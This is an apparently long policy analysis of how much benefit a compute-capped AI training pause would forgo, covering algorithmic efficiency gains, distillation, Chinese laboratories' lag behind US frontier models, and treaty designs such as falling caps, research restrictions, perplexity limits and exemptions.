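Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that catch-up may be uneven. Most of the historical gain came from one change of architecture, with long periods of small refinements before and after it. If someone found a comparable improvement on the Transformer during a pause, models under the cap could improve a great deal within a year or two. Otherwise, they might improve little over several years.

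### Better data and stronger teachers

Much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress is better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by pairing each year's published training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collection from each of those years, and training small models on the combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as multiplying compute by 12, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped only as much as multiplying it by 3.7.

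Together, the two improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, a model under a 10^24 cap would need almost 14 years to match the frontier model in the table of catch-up times. The real rate is probably higher, because the experiments used at most a hundred-thousandth of the compute the MIRI ceiling allows and tested only pretraining. The tests were also fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice, and would not show gains in programming or long problems.

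It's unclear how much longer data can keep improving. Most of the newer collections are different selections from the same archive of web pages, and more careful selection can only help so much. A developer who wants to train a small model on tens of trillions of tokens under a cap of 10^24 FLOP also can't discard much text. Synthetic data could remove this limit, but Patel and Han did not test it.

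Synthetic data and distillation are closely related, and both can save a great deal of compute. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) puts most of the progress of recent years down to data, although it sees signs that new architectures and training methods are starting to contribute more. An early example of distillation, a 2019 model called DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute, as Epoch AI recounts. A saving of that size would reduce a 500-fold gap to about 15-fold in one step. DistilBERT was a small model with a small teacher, however, and nobody has shown that a frontier model's ability on long tasks can be transferred so cheaply. (Chinese laboratories short of chips provide more recent evidence.)

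The catch-up rate therefore depends on whether a treaty counts a teacher's training compute towards its student's total. If it does, rates of twofold or threefold a year become more plausible than 16-fold. It is hard to say how much slower progress would be. When Ho, Denain and colleagues added distilled models to their data, their estimate fell only from sixfold to fivefold a year, but companies often don't disclose which models they distilled.

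### Finding new methods with small experiments

Developers can catch up only if somebody keeps finding better methods, and large companies usually test new methods with a great deal of compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute that went into developing each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019, or to a cluster of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

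The other half needed more, and the requirement doubled every year among innovations that used significant resources. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable in a small test. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas work at small scale and fail at large scale.

Limiting the size of experiments matters less for catch-up than for frontier research. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP doesn't have enough compute to test each idea at full size. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, every developer can do so, and 500 full-size tests would take no more compute than that single frontier run. Researchers might never discover methods that help only above 10^26 FLOP, but capped models could not have used them anyway. Those missing methods would matter once the pause ended and developers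 began to train larger models again.

Money could be a tighter limit, because companies may spend less on research if they can't apply the results to a frontier model. Negotiators could also slow progress on purpose, by restricting research on algorithms or lowering the cap as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that they would have to lower it if catastrophically dangerous models became possible under the existing cap.

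### The gap to a frontier that never stopped

Capped models that matched the last pre-pause model would still be behind the models that would have existed without a pause. Developers would have applied the same improved methods to ever larger training runs. If frontier compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the lead of those hypothetical models over the capped ones would also have grown fivefold a year, however quickly methods improved.

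The table shows both gaps for a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. Each figure is the frontier's effective compute divided by the best capped model's.

| Years into the pause | Fixed pre-pause frontier | Frontier without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 83 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 14 | 12,500 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 62,500 |
| 5 | capped model ahead by a factor of 16 | 1.6 million |

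On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, a 500-fold difference in compute corresponds to 1.04 points, about the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 points a year on this scale, with about 0.30 coming from better methods. At that rate of improvement in methods, capped models would after three years be almost level with the pre-pause frontier but 1.9 points behind where the frontier would otherwise have been. Developers under a cap would therefore keep slightly more than half of the usual yearly progress. In Merali's experiments, something other than compute accounted for a similar share of the yearly gain in productivity, just over 40%.

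The gaps in the second column could be too large or too small. They would be too large if compute growth had fallen below fivefold a year without a pause. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more cautious figure of tenfold a year for compute and methods combined, compared with the thirtyfold implied here. But if larger runs benefit more from each new method, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, the frontier without a pause would pull away from capped models faster than the table shows. Stronger models might also have sped up AI research. For research and other long tasks, the benefit lost to the pause could therefore keep growing even after capped models had passed the best models from before it.

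### Facts that a small model cannot store

Better methods may never close the gap in factual knowledge. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposed that a model's capability per parameter rises exponentially, and on reasoning benchmarks it has doubled about every three and a half months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested whether the same is true of memory for facts, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026.

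If it were, models of a given size should have gained about 15 percentage points a year on the paper's test of factual recall. They gained about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers had taught small models to reason better without adding parameters, but not to store more facts. Recall improved only with size, by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

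A compute cap indirectly limits model size. By the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, the best dense model has 96 billion parameters when trained with 10^24 FLOP and 2.3 trillion when trained with 5 × 10^26. This 24-fold difference in size corresponds to about 20 points of recall, and this evidence suggests the recall gap would remain however long the pause lasted. An 8-billion-parameter model, which a small clinic could run more cheaply, would score about 16 points lower than the 96-billion-parameter model.

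A mixture-of-experts model might store more facts, because a compute cap limits its active parameters rather than the total. But such a model needs more memory, which phones and desktop computers lack. A simpler solution is for the model to look up facts such as drug interactions, online or in a good local database, instead of storing them. Looking things up helps less when a researcher wants the model to notice a connection between two obscure results that nobody thought to search for.

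## Laboratories short of chips as a natural experiment

Chinese laboratories have spent years training language models with far less compute than their American rivals, largely because the US restricts exports of advanced chips. Their record shows how close developers short of compute can stay to a moving frontier, and gives some idea of what would happen to developers under a cap once the frontier stopped moving.

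### How far behind they are

In a December 2026 analysis, the newsletter ChinaTalk concluded that Chinese AI progress would slow if American companies slowed down. The analysis relies on four figures, one from Epoch AI and three from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

| Figure | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| American advantage in AI compute | about 16-fold | IFP, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |
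| Lag that this advantage predicts | about 13 months | IFP, from past gains in capability with compute |
| Average lag since 2023 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Lag that distillation recovers | about 6.5 months | IFP, partly from experiments with DeepSeek-R1 |

The evidence is strongest for the observed lag. Epoch AI compared release dates on its Capabilities Index and found that the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months.

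The 13-month prediction is plausible. If a follower uses the same methods as the leader but R times less compute, and the frontier's effective compute grows G-fold a year, then

lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(G)

A 16-fold disadvantage produces a 13-month lag if G is about 13. The growth rates used earlier for a frontier without a pause, 10-fold and 30-fold a year, would give lags of 14 and 10 months.

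The estimate for distillation is much less certain. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens recovering half of the lag to having four times as many chips. That would leave a lag of 6.5 months, which closely fits the observed one. But ChinaTalk thinks the true lag is about two months longer than Epoch's figure, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before release. If so, distillation and everything else together have recovered only about four months.

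In another 2026 report, IFP instead uses a tenfold compute advantage and an 8-month lag, which would grow by 7 months if American companies could stop distillation. It attributes the 7 months to "a US industry estimate". The formula above predicts a lag of only 11 months for a tenfold advantage, so distillation would have shortened the lag by three months rather than seven. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also gives a lower range, estimating that a lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Distillation therefore seems to shorten the lag by three to seven months, which is equivalent to having roughly two to four times as much compute.

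Individual models fit this pattern. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, on cyber tasks, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reports. AISI warned against generalising from the estimate. That month, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took a similar view. A joint US-UK government assessment, however, put K3 about six months behind in cybersecurity, according to Chris McGuire in a briefing by the think tank CFR.

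### What followers take from leaders

#### Outputs of stronger models

Frontier developers have no stronger model to imitate, so they rely on reinforcement learning. The Hindustan Times reports that American companies now spend over half of their compute on it and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can skip much of that trial and error by training on solutions that the leader's model has already produced. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that American data centres generate these solutions, which frees Chinese chips for other uses. Once one Chinese developer has trained on them, others can distil from its model.

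Chinese companies appear to use distillation on a large scale. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a report by Anthropic that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic was reporting over 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants Congress to act against them. Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, and Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center told DW that Kimi owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources. The message counts also don't measure how much the collected text improved the companies' models.

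DeepSeek's own experiments provide more direct evidence. DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples produced with R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, compares the fine-tuned models with R1 on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
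| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for the same score several-fold on GPQA Diamond and a hundredfold or more on MATH. Such a large difference suggests that neither test gives a reliable figure for general ability. Ho also looked at OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than their teachers. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but mini models often do worse at recalling facts. He tentatively concludes that distillation cuts compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but less than tenfold. IFP's estimate implies a similar saving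 of fourfold, although both estimates rely partly on the same DeepSeek experiments.

Training a student model by distillation takes little compute. Ho estimates the R1 data at around 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, under 1% of the MIRI draft's post-training cap. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and training the same student on all of them would use about a fifth of the cap.

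#### Proven methods and cheaper materials

Followers can also copy methods. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch speculatively estimates that o1 took ten times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-R1, one of those models.

Ho doubts that copying makes up for much of a tenfold gap, because leaders also copy followers, and a follower still has to work out which methods matter and spend months on a new training run. If copying saved most of the research, followers should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax's share was larger than that of the American company used for comparison, but the share at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) was not. Three companies are too few to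 settle the matter.

The third channel is the market for training materials. These include specialised datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice settings, such as a software project with automatic tests, where a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. According to ChinaTalk, frontier laboratories pay a premium for new materials of both kinds, and vendors often sell them to others months later for much less. ChinaTalk gives the example of a follower paying a tenth of the original price, but doesn't measure the actual saving. In a pause, existing materials would keep getting cheaper, but vendors would lose the frontier customers who pay for the most expensive new ones.

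#### What happened when the supply shrank

In autumn 2026, American companies made distillation harder by hiding more of their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

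Unfortunately, other things changed at the same time. The US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Artificial Analysis revised its index. The new defences also leave much of a model's work visible. A customer who uses Claude for programming still sees its code and most of its actions, and can check the code by running tests. Chinese laboratories can train on those records and then do their own reinforcement learning.

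### Whether scarcity makes laboratories more efficient

Kyle Chan argued in testimony to a US House committee that efficiency is far more central to research at Chinese laboratories, largely because they have no alternative. DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention is a well-known result of that research. If a shortage of chips produces such methods, a compute cap might speed up the discovery of more.

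Ho thinks it more likely that laboratories with the most compute find new methods faster. They can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI also developed the Transformer, modern scaling laws and reasoning models. ChinaTalk agrees. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* takes a middle position, that Chinese laboratories lead in efficiency research but mostly use it to build products that imitate American ones.

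Ho's argument is stronger on where the largest advances came from, and Chan's is stronger on what laboratories choose to study. Under a cap, researchers at the richest companies would have the same reason to make small training runs efficient as DeepSeek has now, but they would have much more compute for experiments. In this respect, the Chinese record probably understates what developers could achieve under a cap.

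### When the leader stops

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes the usual seven-month figure as a backward-looking gap, meaning the time since the frontier was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the current frontier, matters more for a pause. The two are equal only if the follower progresses as fast as the leader did.

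ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports two forecasts of when China will have an equivalent to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026. A co-founder of Zhipu predicted one before the end of that year, and the think tank IAPS expects one in February 2027. These forecasts suggest that Chinese laboratories will trail by roughly eight to ten months while frontier development continues.

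In a pause, the follower's compute would stop growing and it would have no new models to learn from. IFP's figures imply that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so a seven-month lag is a 4.5-fold difference. The table shows how long the follower would need to close the gap through better methods alone, assuming they improve efficiency threefold to sixfold a year. It starts from Kimi K2.5, which took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The second row uses the ten-month lag that some private tests suggest.

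| Lag when the pause begins | Runs stay at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Runs shrink to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.8 to 1.4 years | 1.8 to 3.0 years |
| 10 months | 1.2 to 1.9 years | 2.2 to 3.5 years |

The same rates gave 3.5 to 5.7 years for a 10^24 cap when the calculation started from the raw difference in training compute. The times based on the Chinese laboratories' record are shorter because that record includes what the laboratories have already gained from American models. Their benchmark scores may also overstate their models' abilities. If methods improve more slowly once new teacher models stop appearing, all of these times are too short.

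#### How far a fixed teacher can take a student

Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has reportedly banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead. The Hindustan Times compares followers to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. On this view, followers in a pause would approach the last frontier models and then slow down sharply.

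They would probably not slow down at once, because a teacher remains useful for years. Developers could collect far more of its output than the 4 billion tokens used with R1 and concentrate on the tasks where their students were weakest. They could also have the teacher attempt a problem many times and keep only the solutions that pass a test. A student trained on those solutions might do better on one attempt than its teacher usually does. A company could block access to a closed teacher, but not to open-weight models such as Kimi K3, whose reasoning users can read in full.

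Evidence that students can outperform their teachers is thin. None of the four Qwen students in the table matched R1 on any of the three tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes a White House claim that distilled models never reproduce the full performance of the original, citing GLM 5.1's cybersecurity skills. But GLM's developer may have added those skills in other ways, so the example doesn't show what distillation alone can do.

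Reinforcement learning after distillation is a more promising way for a student model to surpass its teacher. NAVER's medical consultation model gained more from reinforcement learning than from imitating Kimi K3, and the larger gain did not depend on Kimi K3 writing better replies. Ho also expects followers to need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. Reinforcement learning works best in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. In work that only an expert can judge, such as choosing a research question, a student has less feedback to learn from once it has learned what its teacher knows.

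### How a chip shortage differs from a cap

Chinese laboratories have often trained well above 10^24 FLOP, so their record is better evidence about a cap of 10^25 than about one of 10^24. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5 would both exceed the MIRI ceiling, and the White House asserts that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on some of Nvidia's best chips, rented in Thailand. A lower cap would also weaken distillation, because a student model gains less the smaller it is relative to its teacher. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the same broad abilities. The best size for a dense model trained with 10^24 FLOP is 24 times smaller than for one trained with 5 × 10^26, according to the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues.

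In another respect, a chip shortage is harsher than a cap. Lennart Heim argued in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) that export controls harm a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run, because a country with few chips can still concentrate them on one run. CFR reports that DeepSeek admits it lacks the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. A cap would limit each run but leave companies with their chips, which they could use to serve existing models, generate training data and test new methods.

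Chinese laboratories have also been free to improve their own methods and adopt those published by others. A treaty that restricted research on algorithms, as the MIRI draft would, could block the main way they have advanced without more chips or stronger teacher models.

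## How research restrictions, exemptions and falling caps change the benefit

A better training method makes capped models more useful, but it also helps anyone who wants to train a dangerous model below the cap. The benefit of training during a pause therefore depends as much on the treaty's rules for research and exemptions as on the cap.

The formula for catch-up time applies to the danger too. Let F be the compute used to train the best pre-pause model, and D the compute a dangerous model would need with the methods available when the pause begins. If methods become g times as efficient each year, models at the cap match the pre-pause frontier after ln(F / cap) / ln(g) years and become dangerous after ln(D / cap) / ln(g) years. The time in between is

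ln(D / F) / ln(g)

Capped general models would be both safe and better than anything from before the pause only for a limited period. The level of the cap doesn't change the length of this period, because raising the cap brings the benefit and the danger forward by the same amount. If a dangerous model needs ten times the compute of the pre-pause frontier, the period lasts 2.1 years with training efficiency tripling each year, and 1.3 years with it rising sixfold.

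MIRI stresses that nobody knows D. If D is lower than F, some models already in use are dangerous. In that case, Scher and colleagues say, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how developers train it. If a pause started too late, people could therefore lose some pre-pause models.

The formula treats usefulness and danger as one quantity. That is roughly right for general models but wrong for a weather model, which can improve without getting closer to superintelligence. The table compares four designs on this basis.

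| Design | General open-weight models | Domain fine-tunes | Scientific foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap, free research | improve every year | gain better methods and base models | gain better methods |
| Falling cap | get cheaper but no stronger | keep old base models | largest runs soon become illegal |
| Fixed cap, restricted research | improve once, then slowly | can use new data with known methods | need approval for new designs |
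| Limit on measured capability | get cheaper up to the limit | can start from any base model within the limit | unaffected unless they have their own limit |

### A fixed cap with free research

The simplest of the four designs fixes the cap and leaves researchers free to improve methods. The catch-up times calculated earlier are based on this design. It is the best one for users of general models, who would get better models every year.

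Scher and colleagues reject relying on a compute cap alone because better algorithms would keep raising capability. Their treaty would require any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the cluster size that inspectors have to watch would fall by two-thirds each year. It would reach a single H100 after about two and a half years, and eventually an ordinary home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

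MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. Inspectors might have little warning of a similar discovery during a pause. Scher and colleagues also worry that an approach to AI outside deep learning could need far less compute.

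Gundlach and colleagues argue that most past gains depended on growing compute. If they are right, danger would arrive more slowly under a fixed cap than these figures suggest. But general models would also improve more slowly, which would weaken the main reason for choosing this design.

### A cap that falls as methods improve

Both the MIRI draft and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues allow for changes to the cap. To stop the best permitted model from getting stronger, negotiators would have to lower the cap as fast as methods improve:

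cap after T years = starting cap / g^T

The table starts from 10^24 FLOP.

| Years into the pause | 3-fold yearly gain | 6-fold | 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 9.5 × 10^17 |

If the cap fell in step with gains in training efficiency, general models would become cheaper to train but no more capable. They might get worse at recalling facts, because a lower cap means a smaller model. If efficiency tripled each year, the cap after three years would allow a compute-optimal model about a fifth of the original size. That model would score about 11 points lower on factual recall, based on the estimate that recall changes by 15 points for each tenfold change in size.

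A falling cap would affect scientific models most, because it would fall at the pace of progress in language models. Training a new protein model with as much compute as ESMC 6B (2.4 × 10^23 FLOP) would become illegal after 16 months if the cap fell threefold a year, and after ten months if it fell sixfold. Negotiators could avoid this by lowering the cap only for general models. Fine-tuning would be less affected. If the post-training cap also fell threefold a year, it would take more than four years to reach 10^21 FLOP, about what Basecamp used to fine-tune EDEN for recombinases.

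The hard part of lowering the cap is choosing how fast it should fall, because published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency differ by much more than a factor of two. If regulators assume a threefold yearly gain and the true figure is sixfold, after five years developers will have 32 times the effective compute that the treaty intended. The opposite mistake would make the cap 32 times too strict.

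### A cap with restricted research

Scher and colleagues would keep the cap fixed and restrict research that would make the cap less effective. Inspectors would check that training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist of methods that existed before the agreement. A new algorithm in such a run would be evidence of forbidden research. Smaller runs would need no approval, so inspectors would also rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but hope to keep the harm outside AI negligible.

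General models could still improve for a while. Developers differ widely in efficiency, so many could gain a lot by adopting existing methods. A whitelist might even help to spread those methods, since a company would presumably have to disclose a secret technique to inspectors to keep using it. Developers could also distil pre-pause models, unless negotiators counted the teacher models' compute toward the cap. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, it would reduce a 500-fold compute gap to 125-fold. After that, further gains would have to come mainly from data, and MIRI expects the agreement to limit those to some extent too. General models trained under the cap would probably never catch up with the strongest pre-pause models.

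Fine-tuning for a single field would lose much less, because a hospital, for example, can apply known methods to new private data. The effect on scientific models is harder to predict. Scher and colleagues want to allow safe, narrow models, but the largest protein and genome models would need approval. Some of these, such as Evo 2, also use new designs, and a design that handles long DNA sequences well might also handle long documents. Google's researchers likewise introduced the Transformer for translation before it spread to other uses. Regulators would have to judge which discoveries in a narrow field could make general models more powerful.

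Restricting research also weakens the case for a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP. With methods frozen, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would still be weaker than the pre-pause frontier models, which MIRI did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense in 2025. A tenfold higher cap would therefore add little danger if everyone obeyed the rules. The lower cap protects against someone secretly developing better methods. To match a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, they would need a 500-fold gain in efficiency under a 10^24 cap, but only a 50-fold gain under a 10^25 cap. The better inspectors are at finding hidden research, the less reason to give up the benefits of the higher cap.

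### A limit on measured capability

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limiting what models can do, as measured by how well each pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Under the proposal in his essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, developers would agree not to pass a certain score until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki set no initial limit or starting date, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

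OpenAI reports log-perplexity (another name for the loss) on its own internal code, so the figures can't be compared with the losses on general text given earlier.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

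Under a limit like this, developers could use better methods to reach the permitted score with less compute, but not to exceed it. At MIRI's estimate of about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs around $500 million. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, an equally good model would cost about $2.3 million after three years. If negotiators set the limit at the pre-pause frontier, a group of hospitals could then afford to train a general model of that quality and adapt it to their own records. Lower costs would also help anyone trying to exceed the limit secretly, so inspectors would still need to monitor chips.

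MIRI objects that nobody can measure capability until a model exists. Using perplexity partly avoids this problem, because a developer can estimate the score from smaller runs, measure it throughout training and stop at the limit. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores though they are almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay at GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built something close to GPT-5.2. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore let permitted models become much stronger through post-training.

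Comparing scores between companies is also difficult. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it used OpenAI's test data and the same way of dividing text into tokens. A company could also get round the limit by leaving most code out of pretraining, so that the model scores badly on a test made of code, and teaching it to program afterwards. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Perplexity still has one clear advantage over a fixed compute cap, because it reflects better pretraining methods.

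A limit measured on code or ordinary text would not affect protein or weather models. EDEN's developers could train a successor with as much compute as they could afford, unless regulators set a separate limit for biology.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to compute limits, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He wants a regulator to block the training or release of models above a threshold until their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders propose a similar series of steps. These limits rise as safety improves, so successful safety research would reduce the forgone benefit. But thezvi complains that Anthropic has not named a measure that regulators could use.

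### What exemptions could rescue

The MIRI draft invites exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

A medical exemption would make little difference to most fine-tuning, which already fits under the post-training cap. It could matter more for genome models such as EDEN, which exceed the MIRI ceiling. But doctors would miss better general base models most, and an exemption for medical training alone would not supply those. If the exemption also covered base models, a developer could train almost any general model and call it medical. Regulators could reduce that risk by exempting only models that work with one type of data, such as DNA or medical scans.

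Self-driving cars are easier to separate. A driving model has to react to camera images within a fraction of a second, so an old chatbot can't replace it. Almost everything people gained from better driving models would be marginal benefit, and an exemption could preserve most of it.

Safety evaluations produce knowledge more than products. Evaluators sometimes train a model further to find out what it could do if misused, and this training might exceed the post-training cap for a large model. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the restrictions once alignment research had a record of several years' success. If an exemption helped researchers reach that point a year earlier, everyone would get the benefits of frontier training a year sooner, which could be worth more than any medical or driving exemption.

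An October 2026 proposal would halt production of chips that can train AI models but allow supervised research sites. These sites could still run projects that need many chips, such as training another genome model the size of Evo 2 or testing whether a new method works better at larger scale. Supervisors could examine each run directly instead of relying on the developer's description of its purpose. Access would be the main difficulty. Small laboratories might have to wait for a turn, and hospitals that can't send patient records elsewhere could not use the sites to train on them.

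### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently delayed one large training run while smaller projects continued, which looks like a small trial of a pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei explains the company's decision. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and calls it very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

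UA.News reports that Amodei says in his notes to the essay that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was transferring more than 100 other employees.

A six-week delay is too short to reveal much about the benefit of capped training. If frontier models' effective compute grows 13- to 30-fold a year, a six-week delay reduces it by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, far less than the uncertainty in most estimates of efficiency. In Merali's second experiment, a year of progress cut task times by about 8%. At that rate, a six-week delay would add about 35 seconds to an hour's work. Progress may be faster now. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is improving its models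 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even at that rate, six weeks would bring only about as much progress as three months did at the earlier pace.

Customers would also notice nothing at first, because they would be using models from earlier runs. Anthropic told investors in October that it would delay a training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that the company still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It also notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date, so outsiders can't check how long the delay was. Anthropic's smaller projects had no compute cap, and its competitors did not stop. The delay would provide useful evidence only if Anthropic published how much compute those projects used and how much they improved later models.

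In its other, shorter experiment, Anthropic will not use any new model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. Amodei wants a law to extend the waiting period to between 60 and 90 days. Such a rule would affect ordinary users little, since they could still use the new model for other work. It would slow the next generation of models only to the extent that AI was speeding up the research.

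### Whether the remaining benefit justifies a pause

MIRI accepts that setting the cap too low wastes value but still prefers caution. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. That is a good reason to stop increasing compute, but it doesn't determine how far below the current frontier the cap should be. The case for 10^24 FLOP depends mostly on how likely secret improvements in methods are. People who think inspectors could find most of these improvements have good reason to prefer a higher cap.

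The Institute for Progress would steer resources towards applications and diffusion, meaning the wider use of AI that already exists. The unclaimed savings from open models suggest there is plenty to gain from this. But governments and companies could do all of it without a pause, so these gains offset the loss of frontier training only if the pause makes them larger. It might free engineers and chips for applications, or keep specialised models useful long enough to repay the cost of testing them. During Anthropic's delay, however, the engineers moved to safety and security. Investors might also put less money into AI if they no longer expected stronger models.

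Others believe a pause would forgo too much benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father, he writes, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delayed cure may come too late for people who are ill now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also believes that developers can make AI safe.

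 He also believes that developers can make AI safe.

The worry about authoritarian states applies most strongly to a pause by only one company or country. The MIRI draft would bind both the United States and China, although a secret project could still violate it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei expects Anthropic to succeed in building AI safely.

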